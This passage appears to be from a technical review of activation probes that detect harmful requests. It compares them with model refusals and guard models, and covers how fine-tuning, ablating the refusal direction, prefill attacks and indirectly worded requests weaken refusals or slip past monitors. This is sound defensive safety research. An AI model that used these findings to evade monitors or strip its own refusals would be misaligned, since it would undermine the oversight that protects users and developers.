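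Their test on refusal supports only part of that claim. In Gemma-2-2B, they chose the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the instruct model and combined them to approximate its refusal direction. Removing this approximation cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the real refusal direction did. When they instead chose the features that responded most in the base model, about 70% of the answers stayed safe. Only five features were in both sets. So features that already existed in the base model can control the instruct model's refusals, but the ones that responded most to harmful requests before fine-tuning mostly cannot.

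The better approximation had a cosine of only 0.51 with the real refusal direction, which leaves about three quarters of that direction's squared length unexplained, and fine-tuning could well have created that part. The comparison also took activations from different positions, a newline after the request in the base model and the template's last token in the instruct model. Feature drift is therefore compatible with the evidence that fine-tuning creates much of the refusal direction, provided that fine-tuning draws partly on what the base model already represents.

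Other kinds of probe transfer less consistently. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) found that probes trained on base models sometimes worked on the instruct versions. These probes predicted numbers that the instruct models normally refuse to give, such as a country's average IQ, rather than whether a request was harmful.

### Fine-tuning that weakens refusal

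Customers often fine-tune an instruct model on harmless data and find that it refuses less. The model may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may still have it but act on it less often. Refusal rates don't show which of these happened, but a frozen probe can help determine which.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained probes on eight instruct models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. Because the probes came from instruct models rather than base models, the study covers a later stage of training than Tsatsos's. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The fine-tuning data were everyday instructions from Alpaca and Dolly, programming tasks,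 school mathematics and medical exam questions.

In 84 of the 138 fine-tuned versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on everyday instructions raised compliance the most, while training on medical questions did not raise it. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally refused a request about robbing a bank. It answered the request after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused when it was instead given the same amount of training on mathematics.

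Cao and colleagues tested the probes at the request's last token, where earlier work had found the clearest signal of harm, and at the template's last token, where the refusal signal is clearest. They divided d′ in each fine-tuned model by d′ in the original. A ratio of 1 means the groups are as far apart as before. The table gives median ratios for fine-tuned models in which refusal weakened by at least 10 points and for those in which it didn't.

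| Probe and test | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Request's last token, refusal kept | Template's last token, refusal weakened | Template's last token, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| New probe for each version | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen probe, XSTest prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Frozen probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
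| Frozen probe for the length of a request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the request's last token, the frozen probes separated harmful from harmless requests on the main test set almost as well as before fine-tuning. Their AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every version, including one of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In versions where refusal weakened, the activations at that token typically moved by about half the distance between the average harmful and harmless request, but this did not bring the two groups closer together along the probe's direction.

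At the template's last token, the separation fell to a median of 0.38 in the versions where refusal weakened. The more a model's compliance rose, the more separation it lost, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 versions. The representations of harmful requests moved towards those of harmless ones, which stayed where they were. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average harmless request and 1 is its average harmful one, the bank-robbery request fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after fine-tuning on Alpaca and stayed at 1.01 after fine-tuning on mathematics.

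A probe's AUROC can stay high despite a change of this size. Suppose that in the original model, harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 8, with a spread of 1 and the threshold halfway between the averages, at 4. After fine-tuning, the harmful average falls to 4.2 and the spread grows to 1.3. This lowers d′ from 8 to 3.2, or 40% of the original. AUROC is still about 0.99, but the threshold now misses about 44% of the harmful requests. The real results were similar. AUROC at the template's last token never fell below 0.981, but the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests where refusal had weakened, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token.

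Some of this loss is unrelated to harm. A frozen probe for the length of a request also got worse at the template's last token, because fine-tuning on any kind of answer changes the point where answers begin. But the harm probe lost much more when refusal weakened than when it didn't. Within each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusal kept less of the separation than every version whose refusal had not weakened. Individual requests that a model complied with had also moved further towards the harmless side than those it still refused, although both kinds stayed clearly on the harmful side at the request's last token.

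This is strong evidence that the two changes go together, but not that one causes the other, because Cao and colleagues didn't steer or ablate anything. In the models they tracked during training, most of the loss at the template's last token appeared within the first 25 of 200 steps, when compliance had gone through less than half of its eventual increase. That order fits a causal link, but a common cause could also affect the probe's scores before changing many answers.

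The probes with near-perfect AUROC at the request's last token could partly rely on differences in style, as Wang and colleagues' probes did, because the harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench and the harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca. If so, the result partly shows that fine-tuning preserves information about style. On requests from other collections, the same probes had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary harmless requests even before fine-tuning, and they lost up to 0.07 afterwards. The XSTest results are more reassuring, because the safe and unsafe prompts there share the same alarming words and most of the separation survived fine-tuning.

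The token position where probes best survived fine-tuning was worse for catching new harmful requests. On the other collections, the original models' probes at the request's last token caught 27% to 51% of harmful requests and flagged 1% to 6% of OR-Bench's alarming but harmless prompts. At the template's last token, they caught 97% to 99% of harmful requests but flagged 47% to 83% of those harmless prompts. A different threshold would change these figures, so a developer would need to compare the two positions at the same false-alarm rate before choosing one.

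### When the ranking also gets worse

Deliberately harmful training data can do more damage. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six instruct models on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Refusal fell from above 90% to at most 6%. Frozen probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.995, but in 49 of 72 tests their original thresholds were at most 60% accurate (guessing would give about 50%). Cao and colleagues report that these probes used the template's last token, so the poor threshold accuracy fits the Cao group's own results.

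Lee and colleagues also ran the same prompts through three of the underlying base models. New probes trained on these base models reached an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the instruct versions. The information that survives an attack on safety training therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining. But a text-only classifier scored about 0.84 on these prompts, so their wording alone could account for much of the AUROC in both the base and instruct models.

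*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against reusing probes. Duan trained four kinds of safety probe on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested them after the models changed, without retraining the probes. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning, but in only about 2% after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Probes for personal information degraded most. Probes for harmful requests lost at least 0.05 in 36% of all cases, including those with quantization alone.

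Several differences could explain why Duan found so much more damage than Tsatsos or Cao and colleagues. Duan's probes used the last token of the formatted prompt, close to where Cao and colleagues found most of the loss, and covered six fixed layers instead of the best one. Duan's harmful requests were also harder to separate before fine-tuning than those of Cao and colleagues, so the same loss of separation had a larger effect on AUROC. Losing a fifth of d′ lowers an AUROC of 0.95 to about 0.91, but has no visible effect on AUROC if d′ was originally 8.

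New probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that the frozen probes had lost, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than erased it. Duan also repaired the frozen probes without labels by running the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, fitting a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the probes to the mapped activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70.

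Results can differ even for the same dataset. Duan's XSTest probes were the most stable of the four kinds, losing 0.05 or more in only 8% of cases. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a drop of 8.1 points for standard XSTest probes on Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on just 256 refusal examples. A developer can't safely assume that a probe that kept working after other fine-tunes will keep working after a new one.

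### Why thresholds fail first

If fine-tuning raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same but more requests score above a fixed threshold. At the default threshold of 50% probability, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's alarming but harmless prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled models, while AUROC barely changed.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes on six base models and their instruct versions. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in the base model, then applied the same probe and threshold to the instruct model. Both models received requests without a chat template.

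| Base model | Increase in false alarms | Harmful requests caught, base | Harmful requests caught, instruct | AUROC, base | AUROC, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 17.4 times | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.8 times | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.1 times | 38.0% | 57.0% | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.4 times | 42.0% | 54.1% | 0.916 | 0.921 |
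| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 times | 41.1% | 53.5% | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 times | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |

The worst case was Mistral, where the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC changed by only 0.0058. (The increase in the table is slightly larger than the ratio of these two rates because Shire and Kim averaged the ratio over 1,000 random splits of the data.) The probes also caught more harmful requests, since scores rose for both harmful and harmless requests. A developer who checked only AUROC, or only the number of harmful requests caught, would have seen no problem.

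Thresholds with low false-alarm rates are especially sensitive to changes in the scores of harmless requests because they lie far out in the tail of those scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean rises by half a standard deviation, the threshold flags 3.4% of them. If the standard deviation also grows by a fifth, it flags 6.4%. Among probes whose false-alarm rate had moved substantially, Shire and Kim found that the shift in the mean alone predicted the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 27% of cases, and that adding the change in standard deviation raised this to 86%.

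Safety training may make a probe's old threshold less accurate than other training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base version of Mistral for 100 steps on either Alpaca or PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. At the worst layer, the false-alarm rate was 1.4 times its target after Alpaca and 10.5 times its target after PKU-SafeRLHF. They tested only one base model with one set of training choices, but the result suggests that keeping an old threshold is particularly risky when a base model is trained into an instruct model.

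A developer who has kept some harmless requests can correct the false alarm rate by running them through the fine-tuned model and resetting the probe's threshold. Doing this with 1,000 requests brought false alarms back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The method requires no new harmful examples and no change to the probe, but it can't restore the probe's lost ability to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In Mistral, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful requests after the reset, compared with 39.6% in the base model.

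The harmless requests must also resemble those that users will send. When Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, even though the model hadn't changed. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports the same problem with false alarms. A threshold set on a different dataset to flag 5% of harmless requests flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts with transferred probes and 27% with probes trained on the model itself. When the threshold was set on half of XSTest's safe prompts and tested on the other half, both kinds of probe flagged close to 5%. At that rate, the transferred probes caught 81.1% of the unsafe prompts and the model's own probes caught 86.0%.

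## How do probes compare with fine-tuned safeguards?

Developers can fine-tune a separate guard model to flag harmful text, or fine-tune the main model to refuse harmful requests. A probe does the same job as a guard model. To replace refusals, a probe would have to catch at least as many harmful requests as the fine-tuned model refuses, without blocking more harmless ones.

Probes compare well with guard models, particularly given how little compute they need, but they have not clearly done better than refusals. Almost all the evidence comes from instruct models. None of the head-to-head studies compares a probe on a base model with the refusals of that model's safety-tuned version on the same requests.

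### What a flag is worth when harm is rare

The share of a safeguard's flags that are right depends on how rare harm is. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests the safeguard catches, and f the share of harmless requests it flags:

share of flags that are right = h·c / (h·c + (1 − h)·f)

In the earlier example, with 1 harmful request in 1,000, 90% detection and 1% false alarms, about 8% of flagged requests are harmful. Catching every harmful request would only raise that share to 9%, while cutting false alarms to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%. A comparison between two safeguards therefore means little unless both have the same false-alarm rate, and in many published comparisons they don't.

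### Benchmark scores

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a probe, a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, on the final-layer activations of LLaMA-3.1-8B. They don't specify whether they used the base or the instruct version. On the BeaverTails dataset, the probe's F1 score was 82.7, compared with 84.4 for the guard model WildGuard, 71.8 for LlamaGuard2 and 89.9 for BeaverDam, the best guard model in the comparison. On AEGIS 2.0, the probe scored 83.5 and WildGuard 81.9.

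These numbers are weak evidence for probes. Khatri and colleagues trained a new probe for each dataset and copied the guard models' scores from other papers. Also, the BeaverTails labels describe whether an answer is harmful, but the probe reads prompts. The probe is about 560 times smaller than a guard model with 7 billion parameters, not over 1,000 times smaller as the paper states.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) ran the guard models themselves in *Beyond Linear Probes*. They trained probes on WildGuardMix, a dataset with many adversarial prompts, and tested both the probes and the guard models on its test set. The table gives results for probes on one layer of the instruct model Gemma 3 27B.

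| Classifier | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 5,377 | 86.9 |
| Progressive probe | 1.4 million | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, with instructions to classify | not public | 86.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 76.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 2.6 billion | 69.9 |

The progressive probe starts from an ordinary linear probe and adds terms that respond to combinations of activation entries:

score = b + w·x + Σ λ_r (u_r·x)² + Σ μ_r (v_r·x)³ + …

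Oldfield and colleagues trained the terms in order and kept the earlier ones fixed, so the probe can stop after any of them. It stops after the linear part if that gives a probability close to 0 or 1, so only unclear requests need the later terms. This gave nearly the accuracy of the full probe with little more computation than a linear probe. But across four models, the full probe beat the linear probe by only 0.04 to 1.35 points.

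Two of the four models were base models. Linear probes on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base scored 85.5, and those on Llama-3.2-3B scored 83.2. Both beat Llama Guard 3, whose score doesn't depend on which model is probed because guard models read only the text. This agrees with the earlier results of Ermellino and colleagues for small base models, but the comparison has the same weakness, because only the probes were trained on examples from the same dataset as the test.

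The advantage shrinks on other data. When Oldfield and colleagues applied the Gemma probe to ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts count as toxic, it caught 79% of those and flagged 12.5% of the rest, so only about a third of its flags were right. Some of these errors come from different definitions of harm. For example, ToxicChat labels a request for a love story in which the girl dies as harmless. But at the same rates, fewer than 1% of the flags would be right if only 1 request in 1,000 were harmful.

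### A probe and a classifier trained for the same task

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, makes a fairer comparison. Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that Anthropic fine-tunes on synthetic exchanges based on written rules, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team trained a probe on every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, an instruct model, using about a quarter of the same exchanges. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the probe's labels, although labels from the original data worked about as well.

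The probe scores the conversation while the model is still writing, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Many harmful exchanges start harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat those openings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave each position t a weight in the training loss:

weight_t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_s)

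Here z_t is the averaged score at position t, and the sum covers all positions. If three positions score −2, 0 and 3, their weights are about 1%, 5% and 95%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no increase in the loss. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm dominates the loss. This makes sense because one flag is enough to cut off an answer.

The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about such weapons. Each safeguard's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than a classifier fine-tuned from a very small model and almost as well as one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, an error that the flag rate on everyday conversation doesn't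 measure.

### Computing cost

A linear probe on all layers needs two operations for each activation entry, one multiplication and one addition. For a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that comes to:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. Cunningham and colleagues meant their figure to describe Gemma 3 27B, but Oldfield and colleagues give that model's width as 5,376. At that width, the probe would need about 495,000 operations per token, and the guard model about 16,000 times as many.

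A probe adds little compute only because the model it reads is already running. A developer who serves an instruct model but probes its base model has to run both, and the extra model uses about as much compute as a guard model of the same size. The developer can avoid running the base model by using its probe on the instruct model, although the threshold set on the base model may no longer work.

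### Combining probes with other classifiers

Probes are most useful as a first check that decides which conversations need a more expensive one. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

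In a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, or about one in 110 of those the probe had escalated. The probe can therefore raise far more false alarms than would be acceptable if it blocked requests by itself.

The table compares this system with three that have no probe. An attack counts as successful if it got detailed answers to more than five of the (usually eight) target questions.

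| System | Relative cost | Successful attacks | Attempts | Traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Replacing the small classifier with a probe clearly reduced computation, by a factor of about eight. Cunningham and colleagues attribute part of the earlier savings to other engineering improvements. The evidence on security is much weaker. At the attack success rate measured against the oldest system, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 successful attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between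 some of the tests.

A probe and a classifier can work better together than alone because they make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two fine-tuned classifiers' scores were with each other. A weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two classifiers did together. The gain may be slightly overstated because Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well.

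Kramár and colleagues compared their cyberattack probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini models prompted to classify requests. Those models had ordinary post-training but weren't fine-tuned for this task, so this isn't a comparison with guard models. The table gives error rates for the selected probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier.

| Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
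| False alarms on ordinary requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security requests | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 2.6% | 2.0% |

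In the weighted error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Overall, the selected probe performed nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A simple linear probe that averaged over all tokens, however, missed 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts, because a short harmful request hardly changes the average of several hundred thousand tokens. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute the signal.

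Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Gemini, using two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. The combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Attackers who keep adjusting their prompts in response to a safeguard remain a serious problem for both probes and language-model classifiers.

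### Latent Guard and the model's own refusals

All these comparisons leave out the model's own refusals. A probe that mainly catches requests the model would refuse anyway adds little protection, however well it performs compared with a guard model.

Zhao and colleagues built a safeguard called Latent Guard on the harm signal at the request's last token. It takes the difference of cosines they used to study the models' mistakes, averages it over all layers, and flags a request if the average is zero or higher. They report that Latent Guard did as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 on several kinds of jailbreak. The largest difference was on requests with a persuasive justification added. On these requests, with the instruct model Qwen2, they measured an accuracy of 75% for Latent Guard and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. These accuracies don't measure how often either safeguard would flag harmless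 requests with a similar justification.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared Latent Guard and other probes with the models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. It used 15 instruct models with 3 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. The test set had 1,712 harmful requests with misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreaks added, and 536 harmless requests that contained alarming words or jailbreak text.

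A model either refuses a request or doesn't, so there is no threshold to adjust. A probe does have one, which makes it possible to match the two:

1. Count the harmless requests that the model refuses. The median was 4.5%, or about 24 of 536.
2. Set the probe's threshold so that it flags exactly the same number of harmless requests.
3. Compare the share of harmful requests that the probe flags with the share that the model refuses.

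The table gives medians across the 15 models. The last column shows the number of models for which a safeguard was clearly better or worse than refusal, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The linear probe, the small neural network and both text-only classifiers each had 2,000 training examples per class.

| Safeguard | Harmful requests caught | Models better / worse |
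|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% | – |
| Latent Guard, request's last token | 22.5% | 0 / 13 |
| Linear probe, request's last token | 31.5% | 1 / 1 |
| Small neural network, request's last token | 36.0% | 2 / 2 |
| Latent Guard, template's last token | 43.9% | 12 / 0 |
| Linear probe, template's last token | 30.1% | 1 / 7 |
| Text-only classifier, word counts | 23.9% | 1 / 11 |
| Text-only classifier, sentence vectors | 34.9% | 1 / 1 |
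| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% | 9 / 2 |

Latent Guard did worse than refusal, and about as badly as counting words, when used at the token Zhao and colleagues intended. Better probes at that token roughly matched refusal, but so did a classifier that saw only the text. Llama Guard 3 beat refusal in most models. Latent Guard beat refusal only at the template's last token, where the activations also reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

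### Is the probe detecting harm or predicting a refusal?

Mishra and colleagues call a probe faithful if its score depends on how harmful a request is rather than on whether the model plans to refuse it. To tell these apart, they looked at requests on which two models disagree. Take all the requests that exactly one of models A and B refuses. Let p_A be the probability that A's probe scores a request A refused above one it answered, and define p_B in the same way for B:

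dependence on the model's own decision = p_A + p_B − 1

If the two probes agreed on the score for every request and p_A were 0.7, p_B would be 0.3, because B answered every request that A refused. The result would then be 0. If each probe instead followed its own model and both probabilities were 0.7, the result would be 0.4.

Latent Guard's score for predicting refusal was 0.05 at the request's last token and 0.42 at the template's last token. For comparison, the probability that the model begins its answer with a typical refusal word scored 0.49. The probes that best predicted refusal generally beat it by the most. Across 38 combinations of probe, training data and token, those that scored at least 0.25 typically caught 4 to 10 percentage points more than refusal. The rest all scored 0.18 or below and gained at most 3 points.

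A probe that predicts refusal can still catch harmful requests that the model answers, because it also detects cases in which the model nearly refused. At the template's last token, Latent Guard flagged about 94% of the harmful requests that the model refused and 18% of those it answered. But Mishra and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases. In a sample of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals that used other phrases. Some of the probe's advantage therefore comes from the counting method, and a more accurate one would also make the probes at the request's last token look worse.

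Their data also help explain Latent Guard's good results in the original study. When they set thresholds on plain harmless requests instead of altered ones, a linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful requests that the models had answered, and 79% of the jailbreaks. These rates seem to confirm that the harm signal survives, but the same threshold also flagged 35% of the altered harmless requests, while the models refused only 4.5% of them. Llama Guard 3 instead flagged too few requests. At its usual threshold, it caught only 11% of the persuasive requests whose plain versions it had flagged, although it ranked requests about as well as before. Part of Latent Guard's large lead on persuasive requests may therefore come from where the two thresholds were set.

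One result favours probes. A linear probe caught about 47 percentage points more harmful requests than the models' refusals did when its threshold was set to match their low false-alarm rate on harmless requests with alarming words, such as a request for synonyms for "murder" to use in an essay. Neither text-only classifiers nor Llama Guard 3 came close. But at that threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak text, while the models refused 4%. A developer whose users rarely send such text might accept that, but the probe's advantage disappears on mixed traffic.

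Mishra and colleagues tested fairly simple probes at two tokens, so a probe that combines many tokens, like those at Anthropic and Google, might do better. They set each threshold using about 24 harmless requests, so the results for any one model are imprecise. They also didn't test any base models. A probe on a base model couldn't copy the refusals that fine-tuning adds later, so it might be a more independent check. But it could still depend on the wording of a request as much as the faithful probes did.

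### Requests that the model would answer

A developer who keeps the model's refusals and adds a probe needs to know how many of the harmful requests the model answers the probe would catch. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured this on the instruct model Gemma-4-31B-IT. A language model rewrote 647 harmful requests so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same aim. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight tries, but only 12 of the blunt ones.

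The table shows results for the indirect versions. Each threshold flagged 1% of ordinary conversations.

| Safeguard | Caught, of requests Gemma refused | Caught, of requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Probe that weights tokens | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

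The probes caught more of the requests that Gemma refused than any guard model did, but far fewer of the requests it answered than the two best guard models. They therefore did best where a safeguard was least needed, on requests that Gemma already refused. The missed requests were often dangerous. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one, 297 led to at least one answer that two automatic graders both judged harmful.

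Karne traces much of this to wording. As requests became less explicit, the harm signal weakened both in Gemma's activations and inside Qwen3Guard. The probes and guard models therefore tended to miss the same requests, so combining them helped little. With total false alarms held at 1%, flagging a request when either safeguard in a pair flagged it never beat the best single safeguard, and averaging their scores beat it for only one of 21 pairs. Anthropic's combination worked better, perhaps because its probe and classifier had both been trained on the kind of attack they faced, while Karne's safeguards shared a weakness.

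Fine-tuning a guard model corrected much of the problem. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each at all three levels of explicitness. On new requests that Gemma answered, the guard's detection rate rose from 24% to 89%, while false alarms on indirect harmless requests rose from 0.6% to 1.1%. False alarms on XSTest rose more, from 0.4% to 9.4%. Karne didn't retrain the probes on the same examples, so it's unclear whether they would have improved as much.

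## Can a probe's reading be turned into refusals?

Developers can use a probe's score, or the direction behind it, in several ways. A program can change the answer whenever the score is high. Developers can also edit the model's weights to strengthen the refusal direction permanently, or penalize high scores during training so that the model learns to avoid whatever raises them. Researchers have tested these methods on instruct models rather than base models, and some of the methods rely on refusals the model has already learned.

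### Switching to a refusal when the score is high

The simplest method replaces the model's answer with a fixed message whenever the probe's score passes a threshold. It works with any model, including a base model, but every user who triggers it gets the same message, with no explanation.

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, built a version that writes its own refusals. They trained two small neural networks on a model's activations, one to estimate whether the request is harmful and the other to estimate whether the model will comply. They multiplied the two results:

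P(harmful answer) = P(request is harmful) × P(model complies)

Suppose the first probability is 0.98. If the second is 0.05, the product is about 0.05, and the program does nothing because the model will probably refuse anyway. If the second is 0.90, the product is about 0.88. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the program switches to a second version of the model's output matrix, which turns the final activations into word probabilities. Han and colleagues made this version, called the refusal head, by fine-tuning the matrix on refusals written by GPT-4o while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The head contains about 6% of the model's parameters.

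The probes take their readings after the model produces the first three tokens of its answer, because those tokens make it easier to predict whether the model will comply. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns give the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered. The XSTest score is higher when a model refuses fewer harmless requests, and the AlpacaEval score is higher when it follows ordinary instructions better.

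| Method | SORRY-Bench | TrustLLM | XSTest | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 19.2 | 73.5 | 32.6 |
| Instruction to refuse harmful requests | 49.4 | 10.4 | 63.5 | 29.9 |
| Refusal head always on | 2.3 | 4.5 | 36.5 | 17.2 |
| SafeSwitch | 6.6 | 7.6 | 62.5 | 30.6 |

The probes make the refusal head usable. With the head always on, Llama refused many harmless requests, and Ministral-8B's XSTest score fell from 79 to 2. SafeSwitch kept most of the head's safety benefit and nearly all of the models' performance on ordinary instructions. Over-refusal remains a real problem, though, because SafeSwitch still lowered the XSTest score by 9 to 24 points across the four models.

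Han and colleagues report that SafeSwitch reduced harmful answers by about 80% overall, with reductions of 85% to 91% on SORRY-Bench and 61% to 74% on TrustLLM. The probes were trained on SORRY-Bench requests and the refusal head on requests from both benchmarks, so new kinds of request are a better test. Llama answered 6.6% of SORRY-Bench requests when the head was trained on both benchmarks, and 29.6% when it was trained only on TrustLLM. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark that neither part was trained on, SafeSwitch cut harmful answers from 12% to 1.3%, while the simple instruction to refuse cut them to 4%.

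A base model could supply the estimate of whether a request is harmful. The estimate of compliance is useful only if the model sometimes refuses. If a model answered everything, that estimate would always be close to 1, and multiplying the harm score by it would leave the score nearly unchanged. All four models in the experiments had been through post-training and refused at least some requests. The refusal head, which Han and colleagues created by fine-tuning on examples of refusals, provides the wording of the new refusals. SafeSwitch therefore still uses a form of safety fine-tuning, and the probes limit when it takes effect. In a base model, changing only the output matrix might not be enough, since the model would also need to learn to answer as an assistant.

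### Checking again during the answer

A probe that reads only the request can miss harm that becomes clear during the answer. Refusal training has a similar weakness, because it mostly teaches models to refuse at the start of an answer. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first part of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that a 25-token prefill cut refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models.

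Their defence pauses the answer at regular intervals and inserts the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. One version then lets the model write up to 20 more tokens on a separate branch. If these contain a refusal, the program shows it to the user and stops the original answer. Otherwise, it discards the branch and continues the answer. The other version applies a linear probe to the activation at one of the inserted tokens and stops the answer if the probe classifies it as harmful.

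The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B Instruct. The first column gives the range across four datasets when an attacker supplied 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

| Safeguard | Harmful answers stopped | Safe XSTest prompts refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Fine-tuning to refuse partway through | 47–61% | 12.8% |
| Inserted tokens, model continues | 79–94% | 6.2% |
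| Inserted tokens, linear probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a guard model | 96–99.6% | 8.6% |

The probe's 0.4% includes only the answers that the probe stopped. Users would also see the model's own refusals, which affected 14% of the safe prompts.

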